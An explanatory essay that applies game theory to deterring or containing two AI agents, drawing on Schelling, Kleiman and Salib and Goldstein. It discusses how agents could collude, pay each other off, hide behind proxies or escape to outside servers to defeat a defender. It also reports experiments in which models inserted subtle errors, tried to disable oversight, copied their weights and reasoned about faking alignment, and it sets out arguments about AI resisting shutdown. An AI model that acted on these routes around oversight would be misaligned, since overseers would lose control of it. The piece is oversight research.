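# Deterring or containing two capable AI agents whose interests partly overlap

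## How does facing two AI agents differ from facing one?

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a penalty that would make it not worth doing. Courts and parents rely on it, but the theory developed mostly around nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. More recently, some researchers have asked whether deterrence could restrain AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals over many steps and react to what others do.

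In the simplest case, one defender, a developer or state, tries to hold back one capable AI agent. A violation is any act the defender has forbidden, such as an agent copying itself to an outside server or switching off the log of its own actions. Things get harder when the defender faces two capable agents, A and B, which want different things but would both gain from a weaker defender. AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems*, a textbook chapter, points out that reliable individual systems are not enough, because developers, nations and AI systems interact, and each can act sensibly for itself and still help produce an outcome that nobody wanted. With two agents, the outcome depends heavily on whether A and B can make a deal with each other and keep it.

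### Punishment, denial and containment

Much of the vocabulary comes from the economics of bargaining. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) uses "threat" narrowly, to mean a declaration that one party will respond to the other's misbehavior by doing something it would plainly rather not do when the time comes. If it would want to do the thing anyway, Schelling calls the declaration a warning. A threat therefore needs commitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an action that one may later prefer not to take. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) explains why commitment is difficult. A threat is valuable because it influences the other party's choice, and once that choice is made, the threatener may have no reason left to carry out the threat, as when a developer's most useful agent has just broken a rule.

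A defender can deter by punishment or by denial. Punishment, as the RAND study *What Deters and Why* (2018) describes it, threatens to penalize an act even if it succeeds, while denial discourages the act by making it likely to fail. Brookings' *Taiwan and the dangerous illogic of deterrence by denial* describes how the United States could try to convince China either that it would lose a war over Taiwan or that the war would do it more harm than victory is worth. With an AI agent, punishment might be retraining, and denial might be a rule that no file leaves the building without a human's key. Denial both stops attacks and influences whether an attacker tries one, as *Beyond deterrence* (2023) points out about armies.

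Containment means limiting what an agent can do, whatever it wants. In *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence*, Mallory distinguishes coercion, which works only if the opponent can still choose to back down, from control, which takes away options until the opponent's intentions hardly matter. Containment is a form of control, while denial lies between control and coercion. Mallory prefers denial to punishment wherever it is feasible. A lock can serve as both denial and control, because it may discourage an agent from trying the door and it keeps the agent inside even if the agent doesn't know the lock exists.

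### A game with numbers

These numbers are invented for illustration. An agent gains 10 from a violation and keeps that gain whatever happens next. It loses 15 if punished and gains 0 if it complies. The defender can punish only one agent.

A violation is worth 10 − 15*p* to a single agent that expects punishment with probability *p*, so its value falls below zero once *p* exceeds two thirds. This applies a rule from the political scientist Robert Jervis, quoted in *What Deters and Why*, that the expected punishment has to outweigh the expected value of the act. The game assumes that the agent makes this calculation and acts on it. Whether real AI systems do so is a separate, open question.

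The calculation also assumes that an agent who complies will not be punished. Schelling noticed that a threat of destruction deters only if it comes with an implicit promise not to destroy an enemy who complies. If the defender will punish the agent either way, complying leaves the agent at −15 and violating leaves it at −5, so it violates. More generally, if a compliant agent faces punishment with probability *q*, deterrence requires *p* − *q*, the amount by which complying lowers the chance of punishment, to exceed two thirds.

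Now there is a second agent, B, and we assume that the defender always catches violators. If A violates alone, the defender punishes A, whose payoff is 10 − 15 = −5. If both violate, the defender can punish only one and picks at random, so each has a one-half chance of being punished and an expected payoff of 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B complies | B violates |
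|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 0, 0 | 0, −5 |
| **A violates** | −5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |

The threat that deterred one agent no longer deters two that act together, even though the defender's punishment is just as certain and severe.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own, and this game has two that involve no randomising. In one, both agents comply, and neither would gain by violating alone. In the other, both violate, and an agent that stopped would get 0 instead of 2.5. Myerson discusses a game with the same structure, in which two people earn 50 each by being friendly and 20 each by being aggressive, and each does best by matching what the other is likely to do. Everyone should hope for the friendly outcome in that game, but here the agents do better when both violate, which is the worse outcome for the defender.

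Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will violate with probability *r*, violating is worth 2.5*r* − 5(1 − *r*) to A, which is positive when *r* exceeds two thirds. So A needs to be fairly confident that B will violate, but it does not need an agreement or even a conversation with B. Schelling compares this to a riot, where people in the crowd are safe only if they act at the same moment. The authorities have removed the leaders who might have named the moment, so people take their cue from some incident that everybody sees. Two agents that both notice a monitoring outage could be in much the same situation.

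The defender could make the punishment worse than 20, so that even half of it outweighs the gain of 10. For a lone agent certain of being caught, anything above 10 would be enough. The defender could also find the means to punish both agents, or it could turn to denial, which makes violations more likely to fail. If more than a quarter of violations fail, and the defender punishes failed attempts too, the expected gain drops below 7.5 and a joint violation is no longer worthwhile. A lock that is used against A also still works against B, at least until the two work together to defeat it.

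### What it means for interests to overlap in part

Two agents have partly overlapping interests when they rank some outcomes in the same order and others in the opposite order. Schelling called such situations mixed-motive games and thought they included nearly all interesting conflicts. The Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on his award credits him with shifting attention from games like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, to those that mix conflict and common interest.

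He illustrated the mixture with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains, unable to communicate, and each deciding whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins by avoiding Moriarty and Moriarty wins by catching him, they are in pure conflict. If both win a prize for choosing the same station, they have a pure coordination problem. If both want to meet but each prefers a different station, their situation combines conflict and coordination.

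In one of the two limiting cases, A and B have identical interests and can act as one opponent. In the numerical game, their two violations together bring 20 and the single punishment takes away 15, for a net gain of 5. They don't need a deal because they have nothing to settle. But agents that want the same thing may still fail to coordinate. Schelling describes an experiment by O. K. Moore and M. I. Berkowitz in which two teams of three played against each other with all six players on a single telephone line and no codes arranged beforehand. Teammates had the same goal, but they could not say anything to each other without the other team hearing it. A defender who can read everything that passes between two like-minded agents puts them under a similar handicap.

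At the opposite extreme, agents with wholly opposed interests have nothing to agree on. Any weakening of the defender that helped A would have to hurt B by as much, so B would resist it. But Schelling points out that pure conflict ends as soon as one player can offer the other compensation, or threaten damage that both would feel, because they then have something to bargain about. Agents also don't need similar values to have a common interest. Schelling writes that two parties may just be in the same boat, and neither wants it to tip over.

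Two AI agents' interests can overlap because both want a weaker defender. If the defender doesn't read the logs, A and B are each freer to pursue their own goals. This is true even if they have never interacted and each would prefer that the other take the risk of disabling the logs.

It can also come from a bonus for acting together. For example, A might have access to a server and B might be able to write the exploit, so a joint violation yields 24 while two separate ones would yield 20.

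The agents then have to divide the gains, and their interests conflict over how to do so. Each faces an expected punishment of 7.5, so neither will join for a smaller share. If the total gain is 20, A can get between 7.5 and 12.5 without driving B away, and if the bonus raises the total to 24, A can get up to 16.5. The bonus makes a deal more attractive to both agents but also gives them more to quarrel about. Whether that helps the defender depends on whether the quarrel can stop the deal, which cannot be determined from these numbers alone.

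### Two kinds of defender

A developer can directly stop both of its agents, retrain them, or cut off their access to tools and networks, and it can usually read more of what they do than an outsider could. Shutting an agent down both punishes it, if it values continuing, and contains it, because it can no longer act. If a developer can punish only one agent, the reason is probably commercial. It may have customers who depend on both, or it may be using B to check A's work. An agent that can work this out has reason to doubt a threat to shut both down.

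Power over an agent can also provoke it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a two-player game in which humans may pre-emptively shut down a single artificial general intelligence. In that model, an agent has reason to move against its overseers if it values the future highly and confrontation would do it little harm relative to the risk of shutdown. A short-sighted agent does not confront them even when that risk is considerable. Expecting confrontation, the humans have reason to act first. Schelling's point about promises then applies again, because an agent that expects to be shut down however it behaves gains little by behaving well. This result comes from a stylised model, not from observing real agents. The model also has no second AI that the agent could wait for or recruit.

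A state often has only indirect influence over the agents. Different owners may run them, possibly in two foreign countries, and the state can retrain neither. It can fine or sanction the owners or, in the extreme, use force, but it has to rely on the owners still controlling their agents. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that these measures may stop working on an AI outside human control once it can replicate, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy. That is a forecast about an extreme case. In the more ordinary case, where each agent answers to a company, the state has to deal with two companies and two agents, and a penalty that deters one company may have little effect on the other.

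### What the second agent adds

The capacity to punish one violator may not be enough to punish two, as the numerical game shows. Schelling gives a starker example in which a robber with six bullets holds up twenty men. They can overwhelm him if they will accept six deaths and can decide which six of them will die. The robber is safe as long as nobody wants to go first, and he can reinforce that reluctance with a priority rule, an announced order of punishment under which he shoots the first man to move first.

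With two agents, attribution (working out which one committed a violation) becomes uncertain, a problem that hardly arises with one. If a defender knows only that one of them did it and picks which to punish at random, the guilty agent and the innocent one each face a one-half chance of punishment. The difference between *p* and *q* is then zero, so the threat deters neither agent. Mallory describes states that create this uncertainty on purpose by acting through proxies, so that the aggression can't be attributed to them. An AI agent could do the same if it can get another system to carry out the forbidden step.

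The two agents may also form an alliance. Rivals can be useful to each other without being similar or trusting each other, and a defence that could stop either agent alone may fail against one agent's access combined with the other's skill. Even an agent that takes no part in a violation can help by staying silent about it.

Two agents can also make side deals, which are agreements between them, made without the defender, on what each does and gets. Schelling borrows an example from the game theorists John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A seller will accept anything above 10 for a house. One buyer would pay up to 15 and another up to 25, so the price cannot settle below 15 as long as both bid. But the richer buyer can end this competition by paying the poorer one to stay away, then buy the house for as little as 10. The two buyers split a saving of up to 5 at the seller's expense. Schelling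 adds the complication that the poorer buyer cannot easily prove he would have paid 15, and any speculator could claim the same and ask for a share.

Promises of this kind also need enforcing. Schelling writes that enforcement requires an authority able to punish cheating and a way to detect it. Racketeers and nations make agreements without a guarantee of either. A and B could hardly ask the defender to enforce a bargain against itself, so they would need another way to detect and punish each other's cheating.

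## Can an AI agent be deterred at all?

The numerical game relied on the assumptions that a penalty of 15 hurts the agent, that the agent knows about the penalty in advance and believes the defender will impose it, and that the defender leaves a compliant agent alone. A defender can't take any of these for granted, even with only one agent.

More generally, suppose an agent gains *G* from a violation and loses *L* if the defender punishes it. As before, *p* is the chance of punishment after a violation and *q* the chance of punishment despite complying. The threat deters the agent if (*p* − *q*)*L* is greater than *G*. An agent with nothing to lose has an *L* of zero. An agent that fails to foresee the penalty, or thinks the defender is bluffing, has a low estimate of *p*, and one that expects punishment even if it complies has a high estimate of *q*. The agent acts on its own estimates,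 so a threat that the defender would certainly carry out doesn't deter an agent that doesn't know this.

### What an AI agent could lose

Shutdown hurts an agent only if it interferes with something the agent wants. The agent doesn't need to fear death. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) repeat a well-known argument that a system can't accomplish its goal once someone has turned it off or erased the goal. Agents with very different goals would therefore all have reason to resist both, an instance of what AI researchers call instrumental convergence. But the argument covers only goals that extend past shutdown. An agent that only wants to finish its current job loses nothing if the defender switches it off after the job is done. Even an agent with a longer-term goal, such as making a company prosper, may not mind being shut down if a better successor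 takes over.

The threat of retraining can deter an agent only if the agent cares whether its present goals survive, since the retrained system may be content with its new ones. Retraining can also reduce violations without deterrence, because it changes what the agent tends to do whether or not the agent ever weighs a penalty. The defender may prefer that, but a drop in violations after retraining is not evidence that threats work.

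Taking away access to tools or networks is a smaller penalty and easy to reverse. It can matter even to an agent with short-term goals, since losing a database for an hour may spoil its current task. It is also a form of containment. But some violations give the agent access that the defender doesn't control and so can't take away.

Fines are hardly possible at present because an AI agent owns nothing. Salib and Goldstein point out that the company behind an AI agent owns all of the agent's time and any money the agent earns, and that current law gives AI systems neither rights nor duties. If AI systems could hold property and make contracts, a court could fine them or bar them from certain transactions, much as an attorney can lose a licence for misconduct.

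Unlike shutdown, fines can also vary in size. Salib and Goldstein cite the economist George Stigler's point that capital punishment leaves no room for marginal deterrence, the extra restraint that comes from punishing worse offences more heavily. If a developer shuts agents down for any violation, an agent that has copied one file and expects discovery has nothing more to lose by disabling the logs, and may gain time. A developer that starts by cutting network access for an hour can still threaten harsher penalties for worse violations.

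### Foreseeing the penalty and believing in it

Salib and Goldstein define strategic reasoning as the ability to anticipate other agents' decisions and use those predictions in one's own plans. They suggest that an AI without this ability might be easy to switch off because it wouldn't anticipate that people might want to do so. A threat would be useless against such an agent, but the defender could probably contain it.

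An agent that can foresee a penalty can also work out how to avoid detection, so the foresight that makes it wary of open violations can make hidden ones look safer. Salib and Goldstein describe a January 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately produced a misaligned version of the company's model Claude, meaning one whose goals differed from those its developer intended. The model reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed all its evaluations. The experiment shows that a model could reason this way, but not that current models tend to, because the researchers had built in the misalignment and the model is now old. Secret monitoring may catch more violations, but it can't deter an agent that doesn't suspect it.

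An agent has reason to doubt a threat that would be costly to carry out, such as shutting down a company's most profitable model. A threat to shut down an old model that the company plans to retire next month is easier to believe, because carrying it out would cost almost nothing, but it also deters less, because the model would soon be retired anyway.

### Copies, and agents that expect to be replaced anyway

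One AI agent may consist of many running copies. Salib and Goldstein don't settle how to count AI systems, but they suggest that copies are best described as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. On that view, stopping one copy reduces the agent's capacity, but the other copies keep pursuing the goal.

In the numerical game, suppose ten copies share a goal and the loss of 15 is spread evenly, so the agent loses 1.5 for each copy stopped. If one copy commits a violation worth 10 to all of them, the defender must be ready to stop seven copies for the loss to exceed the gain. But the loss may be uneven, and if one surviving copy could do nearly all the work, the defender would have to threaten all ten. A developer can do that while every copy runs on the developer's machines, but can't impose the full penalty once a copy is on an outside server. An agent copying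 itself to an outside server is therefore an unusually serious violation, because it weakens the threat against every later one.

If each copy cares only about its own run, the defender can deter them separately, but stopping one is no threat to the others.

An agent may also expect to be shut down or retrained however well it behaves. Software companies routinely retire old versions, and Salib and Goldstein argue that AI companies will have strong incentives to turn off or reprogram even moderately misaligned systems. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 40 percent chance of being shut down even if it complies. Certain punishment then adds only 0.6 × 15 = 9 to its expected loss, which is less than the 10 it gains from the violation. To deter it, the defender could raise the penalty above 16.7 or reduce a compliant agent's risk of shutdown below one third. If the penalty is shutdown, the defender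 can only reduce that risk, because shutdown can't be made more severe.

Salib and Goldstein conclude that legal penalties alone cannot deter the AI systems they have in mind. People already want to disempower those systems permanently, they argue, so a threatened penalty makes the systems no worse off than they already expect to be. This holds if the AI is nearly certain it will be destroyed. It is less persuasive for a commercial model due to retire in six months, which would lose those six months if it were shut down today. If the model could use that time to achieve something it wants, it has a reason to comply.

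### Why the two sides might fail to settle

If open conflict would harm both the agent and the defender, it is puzzling that they don't agree on terms instead. The political scientist James Fearon addressed this puzzle for states in 1995, and *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies his answer to humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. The same reasoning also applies to smaller disputes, such as whether an agent may keep running.

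Suppose an AI and humans are dividing resources worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins with probability *w*, and the winner takes everything except a share *d* that the fighting destroys. War is therefore worth *w*(1 − *d*) to the AI and (1 − *w*)(1 − *d*) to the humans. With even odds and a fifth of the resources destroyed, war is worth 0.4 to each, so both do better with any settlement that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6. In general, the upper limit is 1 − (1 − *w*)(1 − *d*), although the printed paper leaves out the first "1 −". The range is always *d* wide, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

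Fearon gave two main reasons why rational parties may still fight. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and an incentive to bluff. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the pot, the AI puts its chance of winning at 65 percent, and the humans put the AI's chance at 35 percent. Each side then expects to get 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the pot from war. Together they expect 1.04, so no division of the pot will satisfy both. At this level of destruction, a deal becomes impossible once the AI's estimate of its chances exceeds the humans' estimate by more than 25 percentage points.

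Goldstein thinks that humans and AIs are especially likely to disagree by this much. They have no earlier wars with each other to learn from, nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of victory, and researchers have little insight into how a trained model will pursue its goals. People may also assume that AI will always be docile and put their own chance of winning close to 1. These are reasons to expect large errors, but both sides could make the same error. The argument works only if they err in different directions. Goldstein's reasons for expecting this are differences in how AIs and humans analyse evidence, human overconfidence and bluffing.

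The other reason is commitment: there may be a deal that both sides prefer to war, but neither can trust the other to keep it. Goldstein's main example is a shift in power. Suppose humans and an AI divide a pot worth 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period decides who gets both pots and destroys a fifth of each. Humans would win with a probability of 90 percent now but only 10 percent later, so war now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to them. If they keep the peace, the AI can give them at most 1 in the first period. In the second, the AI could get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 by fighting, so it will concede no more than 0.28. Since 1.28 is less than 1.44, the humans attack.

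The early war is worse for both sides than a binding agreement that gave humans 1.6 and the AI 0.4 over the two periods. The AI can expect only 0.16 from the war. But it has no way to hold its stronger future self to such an agreement.

An off switch raises the same problem because it is itself a source of power. An agent that accepts one has less bargaining power in every later dispute, so Goldstein expects bargains over off switches to be unusually difficult. He expects the same of bargains over a right to self-improvement, since even a limited right shifts some power.

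Goldstein also worries that a conflict would be hard to limit. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies have coordinated on conspicuous lines such as shorelines, but he doubts that humans and AIs would recognise enough of the same lines.

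Salib and Goldstein start from a harsher model in which the two sides can't bargain at all. Their article shares an author with this account. Each side can "attack" or "ignore" the other, and for humans, attacking includes retraining the AI as well as shutting it down. The table gives the AI's payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
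| **AI ignores** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce other games, and they choose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The model concerns AI systems with some real chance of defeating humans. If a developer can turn an agent off at will, the agent's payoff from attacking would be far below 5000. The table is therefore a poor guide to how a developer and a weak agent would behave, but it shows why fear alone could push two stronger parties into conflict.

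The same obstacles could hinder a side deal between two agents, because they too would have to judge each other's strength and trust each other's promises.

### Would an agent believe a promise?

A defender who wants compliance to be safe for an AI agent has to promise it something, most simply not to delete it or change its goals if it complies. Salib and Goldstein analyse this promise as a set of basic legal rights. Under these rights, humans can still make the AI work almost entirely for them. The AI's payoff is 1500 if it obeys and only 1000 if it attacks, so it obeys. The humans get 3500 when it obeys and would get only 3000 by leaving it alone, so they have no reason to treat it better.

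The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If a one-sided attack is worth 3999 instead of 5000, the two sides have only 3999 to divide when humans exploit an obedient AI. The AI needs more than 1000 to obey, and humans need more than 3000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Together they need more than 4000, so no promise of this kind can work.

Even where the payoffs would allow deterrence, the AI may not believe the humans' promise. Humans give something up every day they keep it, and the more generous it is, the more they gain by breaking it. A company could also keep its word and still leave the AI with very little. Salib and Goldstein imagine a firm that doesn't delete an old model but gives nearly all its computers to the successor. A developer could also get around its promise by retraining the agent to want different things, which may make the old promise easy to keep.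 And if humans expect the AI to grow stronger, they have reason to break the promise while they still can.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make enforceable contracts, hold property and bring basic lawsuits. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because the destroyed party could not sue. They have smaller exchanges in mind, such as giving an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cancer cure. Both sides gain from each exchange, so both have a reason to keep the relationship going, whereas a promise that only burdens the party making it gives that party no such reason.

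Their first table allows a rough estimate of how much trade this would take. If future trade adds *t* to each side's payoff from peace, staying at peace with a peaceful partner pays more than attacking it once 3000 + *t* exceeds 5000, so *t* must be above 2000. Peace then becomes an equilibrium, but mutual attack remains one, because a side that stays peaceful while the other attacks still gets 0. For peace to hold, each side must still expect it from the other. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law could help by giving both sides a common expectation.

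A developer could offer an agent some computing time for its own purposes in return for honest work, or rewards for reporting another agent. But as Salib and Goldstein note, such contracts are at best unenforceable under present law. The agent would also need a way to check that it had received the computing time, and the developer would need a way to check the work.

Goldstein proposes other remedies. Measuring AI capabilities better would narrow the disagreement over who would win, and capping their improvement would prevent the kind of power shift that ruled out a deal in the two-period example. He also suggests giving AI systems territory or a role in democratic institutions, which would require political changes far beyond what a single developer could promise.

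An obvious objection is that an AI could use its new property to become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein reply that conflict is practically assured without rights, so rights at worst delay it. They concede that the delay could be disastrous if a moderately powerful AI used it to grow until it had nothing to fear from humans and nothing to gain from trading with them. To prevent this, they would forbid AIs to improve their own capabilities without human oversight and set penalties by how much a violation helped the AI gain power, even if it did no immediate harm. Their reply is weakest in assuming that conflict is practically assured. If conflict without rights is merely possible, rights may add a new danger, and it is much less clear that the exchange is worth making.

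Others doubt that bargaining matters much if AI becomes vastly stronger than people. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, responding to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the post that introduced the paper, compared humanity's position to that of ants facing people, where learning to negotiate would do very little to help the ants survive. Goldstein accepts that his model does not apply to such lopsided cases. Salib and Goldstein think these cases are further off than they sound, because an AI that is better than people at everything could still gain by leaving its less valuable tasks to them, and an off switch that worked only some of the time would still make conflict risky for the AI. They acknowledge that the gains from trade could vanish if, for instance, the AI's work were limited by a supply of energy that humans also need to survive.

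### How models have reacted to threats

Some early experiments suggest that models can act as if they have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein cite two in which researchers told versions of Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. The models put subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable oversight, and copied what they believed to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside servers. These results are dated, since OpenAI has retired its older GPT-4 systems.

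Salib and Goldstein treat this behaviour as resistance to shutdown. A model could also do the same things to protect the goal it was working on, without caring about its own continuation, but it would have something to lose in either case. Still, a model that resists replacement may not comply with rules to avoid it. To test deterrence, researchers could tell one group of models that they will be replaced whatever they do, and another that they will be replaced only if they commit a violation. If threats work, the second group should commit fewer violations.

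The most detailed recent evidence on threats comes from a different setting, simulated nuclear crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

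Threats usually failed to make the opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that starts with alerts and posturing, and after 18 percent of the actions that reached the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. The most accommodating option any model chose was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 45 moves (6.9 percent).

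Believable threats didn't reliably produce restraint either. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other highly credible, yet the game went nuclear by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2 also found its own copy credible, but that game lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. With only one game for each pairing, it is hard to conclude more than that the effect of credibility varied. Payne suggests that it depends on what opponents believe a player will do. In games without a deadline, opponents trusted GPT-5.2 to show restraint and took advantage of it.

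GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of the eight that had a deadline. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which runs up to 1000, rose from 175 to 900. This fits the idea that a threat is less effective against a player who expects to lose everything anyway. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the stories around them.

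The study is weaker evidence about deterring AI agents than it may seem from these numbers. Payne counted what happened after a nuclear-level action in a crisis already under way, which mostly measures whether a threat can make an opponent retreat. This count would miss threats that stopped an opponent from acting in the first place. The 25 percent figure also needs to be compared with how often opponents backed down after milder moves. The models were playing leaders with assigned personalities, and in some scenarios they were told that the opportunity might not come again. They may have been reproducing Cold War strategy from their training data, and nothing in the game threatened the models themselves.

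Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint came from training on human ratings of its answers, which might discourage aggression until the pressure becomes severe, though he says nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. He still argues that the model's reversal under deadlines justifies testing models under different time pressures, because a model that seems restrained with plenty of time may not stay restrained when it is about to lose.

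## Can one limited threat hold back both agents?

Suppose threats work on both agents, but the defender can punish only one. In the numerical game, a joint violation was still possible when the defender picked that one at random. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, studied the same problem in ordinary law enforcement and found that concentrating punishment on a few offenders can achieve more than spreading it evenly.

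### Announcing who will be punished first

In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, Kleiman explains the idea with two offenders, Al and Bob, who each save $10 by breaking a rule but lose $15 if punished. This is the earlier numerical game, except that Al moves first and Bob sees what Al does.

That change is bad for the defender. When the agents moved at the same time, both complying was an equilibrium. If A moves first and violates, B gets 2.5 by joining in and 0 by complying, so it joins in. A can foresee this, so it expects to get 2.5 as well and violates. This requires only that B can see what A does.

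Now suppose the defender announces a priority rule: if both agents violate, it will punish A.

| | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 0, 0 | 0, −5 |
| **A violates** | −5, 0 | −5, 10 |

Only the bottom-right cell has changed, from 2.5 each to −5 for A and 10 for B. A now loses 5 if it violates, whatever B does, so it complies. B can work out that it would be the only violator and would certainly be punished, so it complies too. Both complying is now the only equilibrium, and the defender never has to use the sanction. The threat works equally well with B at the top of the list.

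The same reasoning works for more than two agents. *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2020) proves this for a government that can audit only some of the people who owe it tax. The government works down a list and leaves alone anyone who settles. The first person is sure to be audited if they refuse, so they settle. That leaves the audit free for the second person, who settles for the same reason. A government that can audit one person can collect from any number of people, provided they can all pay and all follow this reasoning.

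A defender can reuse a threat in this way because it doesn't have to carry out the punishment when agents comply. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2010), in *Carrots, sticks and the multiplication effect*, contrast this with rewards, which have to be paid each time someone complies. To outweigh a gain of 10 with rewards, a developer would have to pay each agent more than 10 in every round, whereas under the priority rule it pays nothing as long as both comply.

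### If one agent doesn't respond

The argument that B will comply assumes that A complies. If A violates anyway, perhaps because of a fault or because it has nothing to lose, it uses up the only sanction, and B can then violate without punishment.

Chassang and colleagues allow for this by assuming that some taxpayers can't settle. Suppose there are 1,000 taxpayers, the government can audit 50, and each taxpayer has a 10 percent chance of being unable to pay. About 50 of the first 500 people on the list won't be able to pay, and auditing them uses up every audit. By the paper's result for large groups, roughly the first 500 settle if they can and the rest refuse. The government would need to be able to audit more than 100 people to collect from everyone who can pay.

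Suppose A violates despite the rule with probability *e*, and B must decide without knowing whether A has done so. B expects to gain 10 − 15(1 − *e*) from violating, which is negative only if *e* is below one third. If A ignores threats half the time, B expects to gain 2.5 and violates.

The defender can fix this by putting B first. B then complies because it would certainly be punished otherwise, and the sanction remains available to use against A. So the defender should often put first the agent that responds more reliably to threats, even if the other is more dangerous. Chassang and colleagues reach a similar rule for taxpayers, ranking them by what they owe divided by their chance of being unable to settle.

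In their laboratory experiment with human players, the priority rule produced more settlement than random audits did, but less than the theory predicts. Random audits did better than predicted because the players didn't consistently end up in the bad equilibrium. Telling each player their own effective rank, given who had already settled, helped more than telling everyone what share of the group had settled. Two agents need only two steps of reasoning, so confusion should be less of a problem than in a large group. A defender could still make the second step easier by telling B that A has complied and that B is now first in line.

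Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. In Boston in the mid-1990s, Operation Ceasefire brought gang members to a meeting and told them that police would concentrate on the first few gang murders committed after it, so no gang wanted to be first. Chassang and colleagues cite an evaluation covering more than 20 years and dozens of cities, which found that the programme had a significant effect on homicide rates. The programme also involved respected members of the community, so the announced priority may not account for the whole effect. Gangs at war are also unlikely to compensate a rival for drawing the police's attention, which makes them easier to hold back than two agents that can make deals.

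### Tipping and warnings

Al and Bob reason perfectly, but many offenders respond mainly to what has happened to them and to others. Kleiman's 2005 report *When Brute Force Fails* describes 1,000 commuters who can each pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, each driver has a one in ten chance of a ticket and an expected fine of $3, so nobody has a reason to stop.

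On these figures, random ticketing deters drivers only when fewer than 300 park illegally, because the expected fine then exceeds $10. Deterring everyone at once this way would take more than 333 tickets a day. The attendant could instead announce a particular group of 100 drivers to ticket first. Each of them is then sure to be fined $30 for parking illegally, so they start paying to park, and the attendant can turn to the next 100. After eight groups, the remaining 200 drivers each face an expected fine of $15, so they have reason to stop even if the attendant doesn't single them out.

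Kleiman and Kilmer call this tipping. A push can move the same people, facing the same enforcement capacity, from the high-violation equilibrium to the low-violation one. Their abstract reports that repeated simulations with an element of chance support two results. Making punishment more likely after a violation can reduce total punishment, because fewer people offend. Concentrating sanctions can also reduce the punishment needed to tip the group, especially if warnings come first. Both results depend on offenders responding enough to punishment.

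*Crime*, by the MATLAB user samil, quotes the set-up of one such simulation from a later book by Kleiman. A probation officer can punish at most eight violators a week. Each probationer starts with a different chance of violating, which rises after every unpunished violation and falls after every sanction. In a model like this, the priority rule can work on people who don't understand it. But an AI agent might not learn in the same way. If it keeps no memory between tasks and nobody retrains it, last week's punishment has no effect on it, and the defender would have to repeat the threat at the start of each task.

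Kleiman also claims that a temporary increase in enforcement can have a lasting effect if it tips the group into the low-violation equilibrium. For two AI agents, this depends on whether one can move first and be seen by the other. Suppose a developer can punish both agents for a month, then goes back to punishing one at random. If A and B move at the same time and have come to expect compliance from each other, they may continue to comply. If A can move first and B can see it, A has every reason to violate as soon as the month is over, a weakness the announced order doesn't have.

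Warnings can also keep accidental violations from spreading. Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, consider a regulator whose threats of harsh penalties are believable only while there are few violators, because prosecution is expensive. If several firms break a rule by mistake, the regulator may be unable to prosecute them all, and other firms may stop complying. A warning lets a firm correct its mistake without using up any of the prosecution budget, which makes it much less likely that mistakes will lead to widespread violations.

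A developer could also give B a warning when it opens a forbidden file by mistake, and the sanction would remain available for A. But this policy lets every agent break a rule once without being sanctioned. That may be acceptable for opening a file, but it is plainly unacceptable for an irreversible act, such as an agent copying itself to an outside server.

### What happens when one agent can pay the other

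Al and Bob can't compensate each other in Kleiman's example. The following derivation is an illustration of what changes if A and B can.

Under the priority rule, a joint violation leaves A with −5 and B with 10, a combined gain of 5. B can therefore compensate A with anything A values, such as computing time or help with A's own project. Any compensation worth between 5 and 10 leaves both better off than if they had complied. If B gives A 7.5, each ends up with 2.5, the same as each expected when the defender punished at random.

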